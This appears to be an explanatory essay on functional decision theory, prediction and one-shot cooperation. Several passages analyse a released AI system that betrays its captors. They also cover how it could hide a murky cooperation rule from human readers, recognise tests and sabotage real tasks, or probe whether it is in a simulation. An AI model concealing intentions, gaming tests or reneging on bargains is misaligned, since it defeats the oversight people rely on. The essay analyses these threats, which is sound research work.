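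Suppose they study the system, understand some of it, and estimate a 50% chance that it will give them half the universe. They can then expect a quarter of the universe on average, which may seem better than their prospects with the next system someone builds, so they let it out. Soares argues that the system now has no reason to share. It can tell that they were guessing, and that they would also have released a system that planned to betray them. Sharing would halve the number of paperclips it could make, without having made its release any more likely.

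A CDT agent would refuse to pay regardless, since it has already been released. An FDT agent can have a reason to pay, but only if people's decision to release it depended on whether it would pay. An honest system therefore has an incentive to make its intentions readable. Soares adds that any system has an even stronger incentive to seem readable while planning to cheat, so people would have to understand it well enough to rule that out.

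He also describes an agent that is honest with only some of those who read its mind. It keeps a rule in a small, murky part of its mind that people overlook but a more capable reader can see. The rule is to cooperate only with those who can tell that the password is "potato". The agent therefore cooperates with the capable reader and defects against the people, whom it treats much like the rock marked "cooperate".

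Hiding something can lose an agent cooperation if it alarms other readers. Suppose that a proportion w of the people Bill meets miss his hidden part and trust him, while a proportion h notice something they can't read and defect. The rest read it in full and cooperate with him, as he does with them. In the running example he gets 3, 1 and 2 from these groups, for an average of 2 + w − h. If everyone could recognise an open cooperator, he would get 2 by hiding nothing, so he would do better with the hidden part when w is greater than h. Soares expects careless readers with a lot to lose to outweigh the wary ones, but he says he does not know how much concealment agents would settle on.

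### The reader's gain and the agent's incentive

Rose may do well by trusting people who pass her test even if the test gives Bill no reason to be honest. Suppose she must decide whether to hand over her cap before Bill decides whether to give her his. If she keeps it, there is no trade and each gets 1. She examines Bill first and hands over her cap only if he passes. A genuine cooperator, who will give her his cap in return, passes with probability g, and a fake, who won't, passes with probability f.

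Bill expects 2g + (1 − g), or 1 + g, if he is genuine, and 3f + (1 − f), or 1 + 2f, if he is a fake. Being genuine is better when f is less than half of g. If the two players had to choose at the same time, a genuine Bill who failed the test would lose his cap and get nothing in return. Being genuine would then be better only if g − f exceeded 1/2, as in the earlier rule.

Rose gains 1 whenever she trusts a genuine cooperator and loses 1 whenever she trusts a fake. If a proportion m of the people she meets are genuine, her average gain over trusting nobody is mg − (1 − m)f. The table takes g as 90% and m as 80%:

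| Fakes who pass | Rose's average gain | Bill's payoff if genuine | Bill's payoff if fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.70 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| 45% | 0.63 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 1.9 | 2.2 |
| 90% | 0.54 | 1.9 | 2.8 |

In the last row the test is worthless, yet Rose still gains by trusting those who pass, because most people are genuine. Bill does better as a fake once more than 45% of fakes pass. The people in Soares's story are in the same position as Rose in the last row. Given what they believe, their gamble may be a good one, but it gives the system no incentive to keep its word.

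If people can choose whether to be genuine or fake, Rose's gain won't last. As more of them choose to fake, m falls, and in the last row she should stop trusting anyone once fewer than half are genuine. A good test can also fail when few people are genuine. If only 10% of fakes pass but only 5% of people are genuine, about two-thirds of those who pass are fakes. Rose should then trust nobody, so Bill gains nothing by being genuine.

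An FDT agent that knew more about its own case would not rely on these average rates. Soares grants that people might approve trustworthy systems more often than treacherous ones. But the system needs to know whether they would have refused to release *it* if it had been going to betray them, and it may be able to find out by checking afterwards what they looked at. Let δ be the probability that they would have refused. If the system must give up a proportion s of what it gains by its release, it should do so only when δ is greater than s. To justify giving up half the universe, δ must be above 50%.

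### Replies to Soares

A commenter objected that people might ask for far less than half. The commenter accepts Soares's argument about large shares but thinks a system might well spend between a millionth and a trillionth of its resources on what living humans want. By the same rule, δ has to exceed only one in a million for trade alone to justify spending a millionth.

Soares thinks a superintelligence could become confident enough to refuse a request for even a single star system, because it would need evidence equivalent to only about 75 coin tosses all landing the same way. It could probably tell if people had looked in the wrong place. This is a claim about how much a superintelligence could find out, and FDT doesn't imply it. Soares also allows that a system that cared less about each additional star would find it easier to justify granting a small request.

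Critics also dispute how well people would need to understand an AI system to bargain with it. Soares argues that anyone who could verify such a bargain could probably build a system that did good things unconditionally, and so would not need to bargain. One critic replies that people might learn to extract what a system knows about a particular question, such as whether it means to honour a deal, without needing to interpret every network. Another commenter considers further obstacles, such as the possibility that a rival AI would offer the system better terms than people could, but concludes that small bargains could still work if people could verify them and the system could not manipulate people.

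The cap trade partly supports the critics, because Rose does not need a perfect test. If genuine cooperators pass 90% of the time, she can let through 40% of fakes and still leave Bill better off being genuine. But she has to keep the fakes' pass rate that low even when they know about the test and are trying to pass it. A method that works on systems that are not trying to deceive anyone may do much worse against such fakes.

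FDT implies only that an agent should keep its word when enough of what it gains depends on doing so. Soares is pessimistic because he also assumes that the system could manipulate its captors, that they could not read its plans, and that few others would punish it for cheating them. Someone who rejects these assumptions can accept FDT and still expect some bargains to succeed.

### When only one party can predict

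Suppose Rose can predict Bill perfectly and he knows nothing about her. If they play the running example simultaneously, her skill doesn't help either of them. She gets 1 more by defecting whatever she predicts, and since Bill can't detect what she will do, her choice doesn't affect his. If he understands this, he defects too. To cooperate, they need something more, such as similar reasoning or a known commitment by Rose to reciprocate. Newcomb's problem doesn't have this difficulty because the predictor has no stake in the outcome.

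Prediction is more useful when the players take turns and the better predictor goes first. If Rose has to hand over her cap before Bill does, she needs to know whether he will do the same. If Bill goes first, Rose can see what he does, but he can't predict what she will do.

Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023), in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, analyse a case in which prediction also costs money. Alice is thinking of letting a company's AI system manage her $100,000. If the company cooperates, they each make $25,000. If it defects, she loses everything and the company takes $150,000. She expects it to defect, so she declines. Then the company shares enough code for her to simulate the system for $7,000 and learn exactly what it will do.

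If Alice always ran the simulation, the company would always cooperate, and she would be tempted to skip it and save the $7,000. If she never ran it, the company would defect. In the equilibrium with trade, she simulates five times in six and otherwise trusts the company without checking, while the company defects 7% of the time. Alice gains $16,250 on average and the company $25,000. Walking away is also an equilibrium. Making the simulation cheaper reduces how often the company defects, because a smaller risk of loss then justifies paying for the check, but it doesn't make Alice simulate more often.

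This result depends on Alice learning the system's actual choice. In *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024), she learns only the probability that it will cooperate. In the cap trade, Rose should then hand over her cap whenever Bill is more than 50% likely to return the favour, so he needs to be only slightly more reliable than that. He averages almost 2.5 and she averages barely more than 1. If reading him takes her any time or effort, it isn't worth doing, and without it they don't trade. The paper proves that this kind of prediction never helps when the predicted player can see the other's move before choosing. It can help if Alice can trust the system a little and the system can't tell how much she has trusted it. In one example, the system then has to cooperate at least 88% of the time to win her full trust,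 instead of 83%.

The better predictor can therefore end up with the worse deal. The 2023 paper includes a game in which Rose would prefer not to be able to read Bill at all. Her payoff comes first:

| | Bill chooses left | Bill chooses right |
|---|---|---|
| **Rose chooses up** | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **Rose chooses down** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Bill does better with left whatever Rose does. If she can't read his choice, she assumes he will choose left, so she chooses down, which gives her 2 and him 1. If he knows she will read his choice and respond to it, he can choose right. Her best response is then up, which gives her 1 and him 2.

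Prediction can also hurt both players. In another of the paper's examples, two people could run a profitable business together, but one of them could steal the other's share by simulating her choice of password. She foresees this, so she refuses to go into business.

### Telling a simulation from reality

A player who predicts by simulation also needs the simulated agent not to notice that it is being simulated. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and reduced emissions while they lasted. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) uses this case to show that passing tests may not be evidence that an AI system can be trusted, because the system may recognise the tests. Suppose a company thinks there is a 50% chance that its coding system is malicious, and that a malicious one would sabotage 1%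 of tasks at random. If the system passes 1,000 tests, the odds that it is malicious fall below 1 in 20,000. But if a malicious system would recognise every test, it would pass them all, and the company would have learned nothing.

Testing works much better if the agent can't tell tests from reality. Suppose Rose runs one simulation of Bill and hands over her cap only if the simulated Bill gives up his. If Bill can't tell whether he is in the simulation, he has to act the same way in both cases. He gets 2 by giving up his cap and 1 by keeping it, so he gives it up.

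*Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024) studies testing of this kind. According to its abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *A new paper on the economics of AI alignment* (2024), a tester who can commit to a testing procedure can screen out or discipline misaligned systems as reliably as she likes by running more tests. Testing can still screen out some misaligned systems if she can't commit or if they have partial clues about whether a task is real. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) likewise finds that repeated tests give even a misaligned agent a reason to behave well most of the time.

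A conclusive clue is harder to deal with. Suppose Bill recognises the real game with probability d and never mistakes a simulation for it. His best policy is to keep faith when he is unsure and cheat when he is certain the game is real. He then averages 2 + d, while Rose averages 2 − 2d, which is still better for her than refusing to trade if d is below 50%. Running more simulations will not expose him, because he keeps faith in all of them.

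Soares expects an advanced AI system to know when it has reached the real world. Reality has far more computing power than any simulation people could run, so the system could test whether it was in the real world by setting itself problems that only a vast computer could solve. It could also make brilliant trades and see whether the stock market responded as a market of real people would.

Soares adds that doubt might not change the system's behaviour. Suppose people promise that if the system gives them half the universe, they will later run many simulated copies of it, and reward it with 1% of the universe if the copies are generous too. The system can keep everything, in which case the copies never exist, or give up half and end up with 51%. This argument assumes that the system cares about the total number of paperclips. A system that cared only about its own experiences might reason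 differently, although Soares thinks it would treat the plan as a threat and ignore it.

### Racing to commit

Since a player who responds to others can lose by it, she may prefer not to respond at all. The unequal demands that Bill and Rose could make by submitting programs show why. A player who *demands* cooperates only 60% of the time, and defects if the other makes the same demand. A player who *yields* accepts the other's demand, or cooperates fully if there is none:

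| | Rose yields | Rose demands |
|---|---|---|
| **Bill yields** | 2, 2 | 1.2, 2.4 |
| **Bill demands** | 2.4, 1.2 | 1, 1 |

If Bill finds out that Rose has demanded, he does better to yield, which gets him 1.2, than to demand, which gets him 1. If Rose knows he will find out and respond, she will demand. Both would therefore rather be someone who demands without looking at the other's choice. This is a game of Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. A driver who visibly throws out her steering wheel wins unless the other driver has just done the same.

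Kokotajlo (2019) argues in *The "Commitment Races" problem* that agents who choose purely by expected consequences will want to commit as early as possible. "Early" means before learning or working out what the other agent will do, rather than early in clock time. These agents would all benefit from thinking longer before committing, but each risks working out the other's commitment before making its own, and then giving in to it.

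Two agents who both commit early can be stuck with incompatible demands. *The Commitment Races problem* gives the hypothetical example of two AI systems that each resolve to punish bullies. One defines bullying as asking for more than the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of its largest possible gain. The two solutions can divide the same goods differently, so when the systems meet many years later, each sees the other as a bully and they go to war.

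A commitment puts pressure on the other player only if she learns of it. One commenter points out that a driver in Chicken can wear a blindfold so that she won't see the other driver throw out his steering wheel. If both drivers wear one, neither gains anything by throwing out the wheel, but each still has to guess whether the other will swerve.

### Whether choosing policies in advance helps

An updateless agent chooses her policy before taking account of what she observes. Instead of racing to commit first, she can wait, learn about the other player, and then do what she would have committed to at the start. Anthony DiGiovanni, who works on conflict between AI systems, agrees that this could prevent merely foolish commitments, such as one made by an agent who hadn't thought of a compromise she would have welcomed. But he argues that she would still have an incentive to ignore the other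 player's demand. If two updateless agents both do this, they play Chicken as if neither knew the other's demand.

In the table above, Bill should demand if he thinks Rose is more than one-third likely to yield. If he and Rose each think the other is 50% likely to yield, both demand and both get 1, even though each chose the best policy given what they believed.

An FDT agent also considers whether the other player reasons as he does. Suppose Bill thinks there is a probability r that Rose will make the same choice for the same reasons, and that otherwise she is 50% likely to yield. He should then yield if r is above 1/11, or about 9%. If he thinks she would otherwise yield 90% of the time, r has to be above about 25%. A modest correlation can therefore be enough to prevent the clash when the extra gain from demanding is small. DiGiovanni warns against assuming even a modest correlation, because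 two agents may accept the same decision theory and still model the problem differently, notice different evidence or take different reasoning shortcuts.

The best reply to DiGiovanni comes from Yudkowsky, who would resist unfair demands just often enough to make them unprofitable. If someone demanded $6 out of $10 and he thought $5 was fair, he would agree with a probability slightly below 5/6, so the other player would average slightly less than $5. In the table, Rose would give in to a demand with a probability slightly below 5/7. Bill would then average just under 2 by demanding, which is no better than a fair exchange. Rose loses little by this policy, since she averages about 1.14 instead of 1.2 against someone who demands regardless.

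DiGiovanni answers that this deters only people who choose their demands with her policy in mind. Bill may have refused to consider her policy for the same reason she refused to consider his. He may also have a different idea of what is fair, in which case he will see her resistance as the unfair demand. Yudkowsky's policy removes the reward for bullying someone known to follow it, but it does not ensure that two strangers will agree.

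Graded responses can at least limit the damage. An essay from April 2025, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (ASI is artificial superintelligence), describes two players who each commit to a share of a pie before looking at the other's commitment. If both ask for 51%, each destroys whatever the other takes above 49%, plus another half a percentage point of the other's share for every point by which their own final share falls short of 51%. Each ends up with 47%. By the same rule, two demands of 55% would leave each player with 35%, and two demands of 60% would leave each with 20%. The players therefore lose little when they disagree slightly about what is fair, but a large disagreement can still destroy most of the pie.

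A commenter on the essay gave a different reason to expect fair outcomes. Refusing an opponent who has become immovable punishes the earlier decision to become immovable, or to create an agent that is. If people hid where their immovable agents came from to avoid this, other players would come to suspect all such agents and refuse them. The essay's author then found a possible flaw in the original argument. A player could make an exception and give in to opponents who had become immovable without foreseeing that exception. This would seem harmless, since the exception could not have encouraged them, but if everyone made it, those who committed without thinking would win and the race would begin again. The author thought the commenter might have the better argument, but was less sure than before that commitment races end fairly.

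## What to do after a mistaken prediction

An FDT agent follows the policy with the best average result. This is easy to accept while she doesn't know how things will turn out, but sometimes she learns what the other party has done before she acts, and sees that she would now do better by abandoning the policy. FDT may still require her to follow it. In the most extreme examples, she knows that the other party has mispredicted her and that following the policy will kill her.

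### Parfit's hitchhiker

The philosopher Derek Parfit's hitchhiker problem is a one-shot exchange in which one side has to go first. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, an agent is dying in the desert, and a driver offers to take her to the city if she will withdraw $1,000 there and hand it over. The driver can't make the agent pay once they arrive, but can detect lies with 99% accuracy. Being left behind would cost the agent the equivalent of $1,000,000.

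A CDT agent who has reached the city sees nothing to gain by paying. An EDT agent agrees, because she already knows she is safe, and learning that she had paid would only tell her she was $1,000 poorer. Both can foresee this while still in the desert, so neither can honestly promise to pay, and the driver usually leaves them behind.

An FDT agent compares the two policies before taking her rescue into account:

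| Policy | Driver judges correctly (99%) | Driver misjudges (1%) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay in the city | Rescued, loses $1,000 | Left behind, loses $1,000,000 | $10,990 |
| Don't pay | Left behind, loses $1,000,000 | Rescued, loses nothing | $990,000 |

She therefore pays, and would pay even if the driver were a much worse judge. If the driver's accuracy is a, someone who would pay loses 1,000a + 1,000,000(1 − a) on average, and someone who wouldn't loses 1,000,000a. These losses are equal when a is 1,000/1,999, or about 50.03%. This threshold is slightly below the 50.05% in Newcomb's problem because the hitchhiker pays only if the driver rescues her.

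### Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes

In Drescher's version of Newcomb's problem, the agent can see into both boxes. The predictor has put $1,000,000 in the second box only if she expected the agent to leave the $1,000 in the first box on seeing both full. When the agent sees that both are full, CDT and EDT recommend taking both boxes, while FDT recommends leaving the $1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that most people consider taking both the rational choice.

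They argue that this is the same as the hitchhiker problem. The outcomes match exactly if we add $1,001,000 to each one in the table above. Someone who is rescued and pays then has $1,000,000, someone who is rescued and doesn't pay has $1,001,000, and someone who is left behind has $1,000, which is what remains when the predictor leaves the second box empty. A policy of paying is worth $990,010 on average, and a policy of not paying is worth $11,000.

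Anyone who would pay the driver but take both boxes therefore has to explain the difference. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that it comes from how the problems are described. The box problem draws attention to forgone money, while the hitchhiker problem draws attention to death in the desert. A hitchhiker who refuses to pay also betrays someone who saved her life.

An FDT agent who sees two full boxes accepts that both are full. But when she imagines taking both, she imagines her decision procedure choosing both in response to two full boxes. The predictor would probably have foreseen this and left the second box empty, so she would probably never have seen two full boxes.

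If the predictor misjudges an FDT agent and leaves the second box empty, she takes the $1,000, because the prediction concerned only what she would do if both boxes were full. The result changes if the predictor fills the second box only for people who would take it alone whether they saw it full or empty. Always leaving the $1,000 then yields $990,000 on average, and no other policy averages more than $11,000. An FDT agent therefore leaves the $1,000 even in the 1% of cases where the predictor misjudges her and she sees an empty box, so in those cases she gets nothing.

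### Bomb

*A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* contains a more alarming example, which MacAskill calls Bomb. An agent faces two open boxes, Left and Right, and must take one. Left contains a live bomb, and if she takes that box she will certainly burn slowly to death. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100.

A long-dead predictor ran a simulation of the agent to see which box she would choose, and put a bomb in Left if the prediction was Right but not if it was Left. The predictor makes only one mistake in a trillion trillion predictions. She left a note explaining that she predicted Right and so put the bomb in Left. The agent is the last person in the universe. She has a happy life, and she knows that she will never meet anyone else or face another choice that someone has predicted.

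CDT and EDT agents take Right and pay $100. According to MacAskill, an FDT agent takes Left and burns to death. She reasons that if her procedure outputs "Left", it also output "Left" in the simulation, in which case there is almost certainly no bomb and she saves $100. Suppose she would pay up to D dollars to avoid this death. Always taking Left costs her D once in a trillion trillion times, compared with $100 almost every time for always taking Right. Left is therefore the cheaper policy unless D is more than a hundred trillion trillion dollars.

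MacAskill's argument against FDT can be set out as follows:

1. If someone is certain what state the world is in and what each option would give her, she should choose the option that gives her the most utility. MacAskill calls this principle *Guaranteed Payoffs*.
2. The agent in Bomb is certain that Left would kill her and that Right would cost her $100.
3. Losing $100 is much better for her than burning to death.
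4. She should therefore take Right.
5. FDT tells her to take Left.
6. FDT is therefore wrong.

A possible objection to step 2 is that a careful reasoner is never completely certain about the world. MacAskill answers that people are certain of whatever counts as their evidence, and that a similar principle about near-certainty would support his argument just as well.

The objection doesn't require a mistaken prediction. In *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) imagines that everyone in the world is in a deep sleep. A predictor simulates the agent to find out whether, thirty years after waking, she would painfully cut off her own leg for no benefit. He is 99.9% accurate, and he wakes her only if he expects her to do it. Under FDT, she should cut off her leg as long as the harm to her is less than about 99.9% of the value of waking up.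 Bentham's Bulldog finds this crazy, because she has already been awake for thirty years and cutting off her leg can't make that more likely.

This case has the same structure as Parfit's hitchhiker, but the sacrifice is more gruesome. In both cases the predictor was right, and the agent gives something up for a benefit she has already received. Bomb is harder to accept because the agent gets nothing for her sacrifice, although she would have benefited if the predictor had been right.

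### Judging by the odds beforehand

Most defenders of FDT reject Guaranteed Payoffs. Demski argues that the agent should judge her choice by its expected value under the probabilities that define the problem, before she sees the outcome. On this view, someone who takes Left and finds a bomb is like a gambler who loses a bet with odds of a trillion trillion to one in his favour and then complains that it was a bad bet. A commenter on MacAskill's essay compares FDT's critics to people who call airline passengers morons for choosing a plane that crashed.

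These comparisons leave out the difficulty in Bomb, which is that the agent can still take Right. The gambler and the passengers have nothing left to decide. In a better example from the same commenter, a predictor offers Bill a bet on a fair coin, in which he stands to win $2 or lose $1. Nobody can make either of them pay. If Bill wins, the predictor pays him only if she thinks he would have paid had he lost. If she always predicts correctly, a policy of paying is worth 50 cents to Bill on average, and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. Yet once he has lost, Guaranteed Payoffs requires him to keep his dollar, so if he always follows that principle, he can never win anything from her.

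Other commenters point out that paying the driver in the city also violates Guaranteed Payoffs. This works as a reply to anyone who thinks the hitchhiker should pay. But a consistent causal decision theorist doesn't think so, and can treat the bet and the ride as further cases where being irrational would be useful.

MacAskill doubts that an agent should ever judge her choices by her earlier probabilities. Suppose someone thought she preferred avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, but has since tasted both and found she prefers hummus. Her earlier probabilities favour avocado, yet she should obviously choose hummus. Demski answers that those probabilities also favour the policy of choosing whichever sandwich she turns out to like. An FDT agent can use everything she learns. Her choices look odd only when someone else's action depended on how she would respond to what she learned. Nobody predicted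 how she would respond to tasting the sandwiches, so she chooses hummus.

Demski also holds that a decision problem isn't properly stated until it includes how agents get into it. In Bomb, that includes the predictor's procedure, which almost never puts a live bomb in front of someone who would take Left. Bentham's Bulldog thinks the rarity of the situation doesn't matter, because an agent who is in it knows what will happen to her if she takes either box.

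### Whether the agent might be the simulation

Some defenders deny that she knows this. If her policy is to take Left, the real agent almost never sees a bomb, so an agent with that policy who does see one is almost certainly inside the predictor's simulation. Taking Left in the simulation burns no real person and saves the real agent $100. Neal used a similar argument to show that a CDT agent should take one box from a predictor who simulates her in enough detail.

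Bentham's Bulldog has two answers. First, we can stipulate that the simulation isn't conscious, so an agent who is conscious knows that she is real. Second, even if she were the simulation, a self-interested agent would care about herself and not the real person, so she would have no reason to save that person $100.

One commenter on MacAskill's essay develops the second point. If the simulation ends as soon as the agent chooses, a selfish agent has something at stake only if she is real, in which case Right saves her life. She should therefore take Right, and a theory like FDT can't give her that advice unless she also cares about what happens to her copies. Another commenter replies that, before she opened her eyes, even a selfish agent would have wanted to bind herself to take Left. The first commenter agrees but says that an agent who didn't bind herself can still reasonably take Right.

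FDT's advice also depends on what the simulated agent sees, which MacAskill doesn't specify. If the simulated agent sees no bomb in Left, the best policy is to take Left when it is empty and Right when Left contains a bomb. The simulated agent then takes Left, so the real agent almost always finds Left empty and keeps her $100. If the predictor errs, which happens one time in a trillion trillion, she sees the bomb, takes Right, pays $100 and lives. FDT therefore tells her to take a box with a bomb in it only if the simulated agent also saw a bomb.

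### How far to trust the error rate

Another commenter thinks that anyone in Bomb would more likely be misinformed about the predictor than be seeing such a rare mistake. If so, an FDT agent should probably take Right as well. Suppose she values her life at $10 million, and there is some probability that whoever set up the boxes puts a bomb in Left regardless of what people would choose. A policy of taking Right costs her $100 when she sees the bomb, while a policy of taking Left costs her $10 million if the boxes were set up that way. Right is the better policy if that probability is more than about one in 100,000.

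Hardly anyone could be surer than that about a note from a dead stranger. MacAskill can stipulate that the agent trusts the error rate, and an FDT agent who trusted it would take Left. But people's horror at this advice may come partly from doubts that he has asked them to ignore.

It may also come from the size of the stakes. One commenter observes that most people wouldn't press a button that gave them $100 but carried a one in a trillion trillion chance of burning to death, and suggests replacing the bomb with a $1,000 fine and making the predictor less reliable. If the predictor errs 1% of the time, a policy of taking Left costs $10 on average and a policy of taking Right costs $99. When the predictor does err, an FDT agent knowingly pays $1,000 when she could have paid $100. Her choice still violates Guaranteed Payoffs, but it no longer looks insane.

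### Refusing an extortionist

Bomb resembles a ransomware attack. Suppose a gang can encrypt a company's data and demand $100 to restore it. Attacking a company that refuses to pay wastes the gang's time and may attract the police, so the gang attacks only if it expects the company to pay. A company with a policy of refusing is almost always safe. If the gang wrongly predicts that the company will pay and attacks, the company refuses and loses its data, even though paying would have been better on that occasion.

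This comparison makes FDT's advice easier to understand, because the gang has a reason to leave refusers alone. But it doesn't settle the dispute, since the company's refusal still won't bring its data back.

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Schwarz uses blackmail as an example against FDT. He imagines someone who has committed an indiscretion whose exposure would ruin her. She can prevent this by paying a blackmailer $1, once. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting who will pay, but not infallible, and the victim is certain that she will never be in a similar situation again. Schwarz thinks she would be insane not to pay. People who refuse are less likely to face blackmail, but, he writes, "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table," because she is already facing it.

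In 2022 a commenter objected that FDT doesn't always recommend that a blackmail victim refuse to pay. Suppose the blackmailer demands $1 and exposure would cost her $100,000. The expected cost of a policy of paying is $1 times the probability that he targets someone who would pay, and the expected cost of a policy of refusing is $100,000 times the probability that he targets someone who wouldn't. Refusing is better only if he is more than 100,000 times as likely to target people who would pay. If he demanded $1,000, the threshold would be 100 times. Most real blackmailers are far less selective than the $1 case requires, so an FDT agent would pay them the $1. Schwarz accepts that the answer depends on how often the blackmailer makes mistakes, but replies that a blackmailer could be reliable enough for FDT to recommend accepting ruin rather than paying $1.

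### Which agents do better

Yudkowsky and Soares's main argument for FDT is that its followers get more of what they want. Schwarz replies that this depends on how one counts. In the problem with transparent boxes, the results are:

| | FDT agents | CDT agents |
|---|---|---|
| Proportion who see a full second box | 99% | 1% |
| Payoff if it is full | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Payoff if it is empty | $1,000 | $1,000 |
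| Average payoff | $990,010 | $11,000 |

FDT agents do much better on average because they usually find more money in front of them. Among agents who see the same thing, CDT agents do at least as well. Schwarz thinks it is better to judge a theory by how well it handles decision problems, regardless of how they arose, and by that test CDT generally does better. He admits he can't prove his test is the right one. Bentham's Bulldog makes a similar point about Bomb, where only the CDT and EDT agents survive after seeing the bomb.

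Schwarz also describes a case in which he can't see any sense in which FDT agents do better. A man knows that having children would make him miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, he would probably never have existed, and he would rather exist miserably than not at all. Under FDT he should therefore have children, while a CDT agent stays childless and happy.

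One commenter replies that the two agents face different problems, because only the FDT agent's existence depends on the answer his theory gives. Another denies that the father could have faced the same choice, since the father's existence didn't depend on it in the same way. Schwarz answers that the son only has to believe that his father faced it. The case is hard to assess without knowing how much of the father's reasoning the son should imagine changing along with his own, and FDT has no settled account of that.

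Schwarz accepts that cooperative people often prosper, and he attributes their success to what they care about. If Bill values Rose's payoff as much as his own, CDT tells him to cooperate in the running example whatever she does. Similarly, a proud person might rather be ruined than give in to a blackmailer, and blackmailers who know this will leave him alone. To design a successful agent for a world like ours, Schwarz would give it CDT and concern for others. That agent would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but he thinks such problems almost never arise.

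This may explain human cooperation better than FDT does, since people do feel concern, pride and gratitude. But it applies to a different problem, because someone who cares this much about the other player is no longer in a prisoner's dilemma. Simple concern for others also leads him to cooperate with people who always defect. Gratitude would serve him better, because he would feel it only if Rose had given him something.

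### When the other player has already cooperated

The dispute matters for cooperation when one player moves first. In the cap trade, for example, Rose hands over her cap only if she predicts that Bill will give her his in return. Suppose she has handed it over. Bill now gets 2 if he gives her his cap and 3 if he keeps both. They will never meet again, and nobody else will know what he does.

A CDT agent keeps both caps. An EDT agent does too, because he can already see what Rose has done and his choice gives him no more evidence about it. An FDT agent compares how he would have done under each policy. As before, he does better as a genuine cooperator if a cheat is less than half as likely to win Rose's trust. If she is equally accurate about cooperators and cheats, he should return the favour when her accuracy is above 2/3, provided that her prediction depended on his decision procedure.

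Bill might doubt that Rose is as good a judge as she claims. Suppose the probability that she predicts people with 90% accuracy is t, and that otherwise she trusts everyone. Returning the favour is then the better policy if t is above about 59%. He should use the value of t he would have given before he saw her cap, because the comparison of the two policies already takes into account that someone who trusts everyone is more likely to hand it over. If he tends to stop trusting Rose's judgement once he has her cap, his real policy is to keep both, and a good predictor would have noticed that.

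Rose can also make the opposite mistake and keep her cap because she wrongly expects Bill to cheat. Under all three theories, he should then keep his own cap. FDT doesn't require him to cooperate with someone who has defected, because Rose only needed to predict how he would respond if she cooperated. Her mistake leaves him with 1 instead of 2.

Bill would face a sacrifice like the one in Bomb only if Rose cooperated just with people who would give her their cap even if she kept hers. If she were 90% accurate, always giving would be worth 1.8 to Bill and always keeping would be worth 1.2. FDT would then require Bill to give his cap even when Rose had misjudged him and kept hers, which would leave him with nothing. But Rose has no reason to adopt this rule, since she does better to keep her cap when someone will give her his regardless. So when both players look after their own interests,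 FDT will often require Bill to give his cap after Rose has given hers, but seldom after she has mistakenly kept it.

### The policy and the act

Both sides agree that it is better to be a hitchhiker who will pay, and that someone who could bind herself to pay should do so. MacAskill suggests that CDT can assess people as well as acts. He can then say that defecting is the right act in a prisoner's dilemma but that it is right to be the sort of person who cooperates, for example because others can tell what sort of person one is. Bentham's Bulldog makes the same distinction for someone who faces a demand for $100. It would have been better to be known as a person who refuses, but once the demand has come, it is rational to pay. On this view, decision theory is about which acts are rational, and how to program an AI system is a separate question.

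Yudkowsky and Soares reply that if it is rational to bind oneself to an act, it should also be rational to act predictably as if one had. They also think the correct theory should recommend its own use. CDT doesn't, because by its standards, an agent who can change how she makes decisions should stop using CDT for future problems of this kind. Some causal decision theorists, including James Joyce, accept this and hold that it can be rational to plan one thing and then do another.

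Philosophers were debating this step before FDT. Andreou's *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice* surveys arguments that a rational agent can stick to a plan that goes against her current preferences. Some of these arguments start from a distinction between judging an action directly and judging a way of deliberating, and conclude that it is rational to act on a way of deliberating that benefits the agent.

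*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* (July 2026) keeps FDT's recommendations but no longer presents them as decision theory. On this view, an agent who pays the driver is, roughly, cooperating with her past self. This makes the payment seem less strange, but one critic objects that the proposal gives up too much. If people ought to make their future selves act in a certain way, the critic wants to rule out a better account of rationality before calling those acts irrational.

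The disagreement comes down to three claims that can't all be true:

- The best policy for the hitchhiker is to pay in the city.
- A rational agent does what the best policy for her prescribes, even after she knows how things turned out.
- A rational agent who is certain of her payoffs chooses the highest one.

FDT's defenders and causal decision theorists both accept the first claim. FDT's defenders also accept the second and reject the third, while causal decision theorists accept the third and reject the second. Bomb makes the second claim look absurd, and the hitchhiker case makes the third look self-defeating, but neither example shows which claim is false.

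Rose doesn't need to know which side is right, because she hands over her cap if she expects Bill to give her his, whatever he would call the act. A CDT agent who admires the policy of returning favours but plans to reconsider once he has her cap doesn't have that policy. To benefit, he has to make sure beforehand that he will return the favour, through a binding promise, a habit or a sense of gratitude. If he has none of these when Rose makes her prediction, she will probably expect him to keep both caps, and won't give him hers.

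## Experiments with people and with AI agents

How well Rose can predict Bill is partly an empirical question. Psychologists have studied it by letting strangers talk before they play a prisoner's dilemma once. More recently, researchers have had language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, play similar games.

### Predicting a partner after a conversation

In a 1993 laboratory experiment, Robert Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan put 99 people into groups of three strangers, who talked for half an hour. They knew that each of them would then play a prisoner's dilemma with each of the other two, for the running example's payoffs in dollars, so anyone who meant to defect had a reason to seem cooperative. The players also predicted each other's choices more accurately than chance.

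In *We can see inside*, Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay (2016) ran three similar studies and combined the results with those of Frank's group and two other teams, for a total of about 700 students and 1,400 predictions. They left out players who had promised to defect, because their partners always believed them and were always right.

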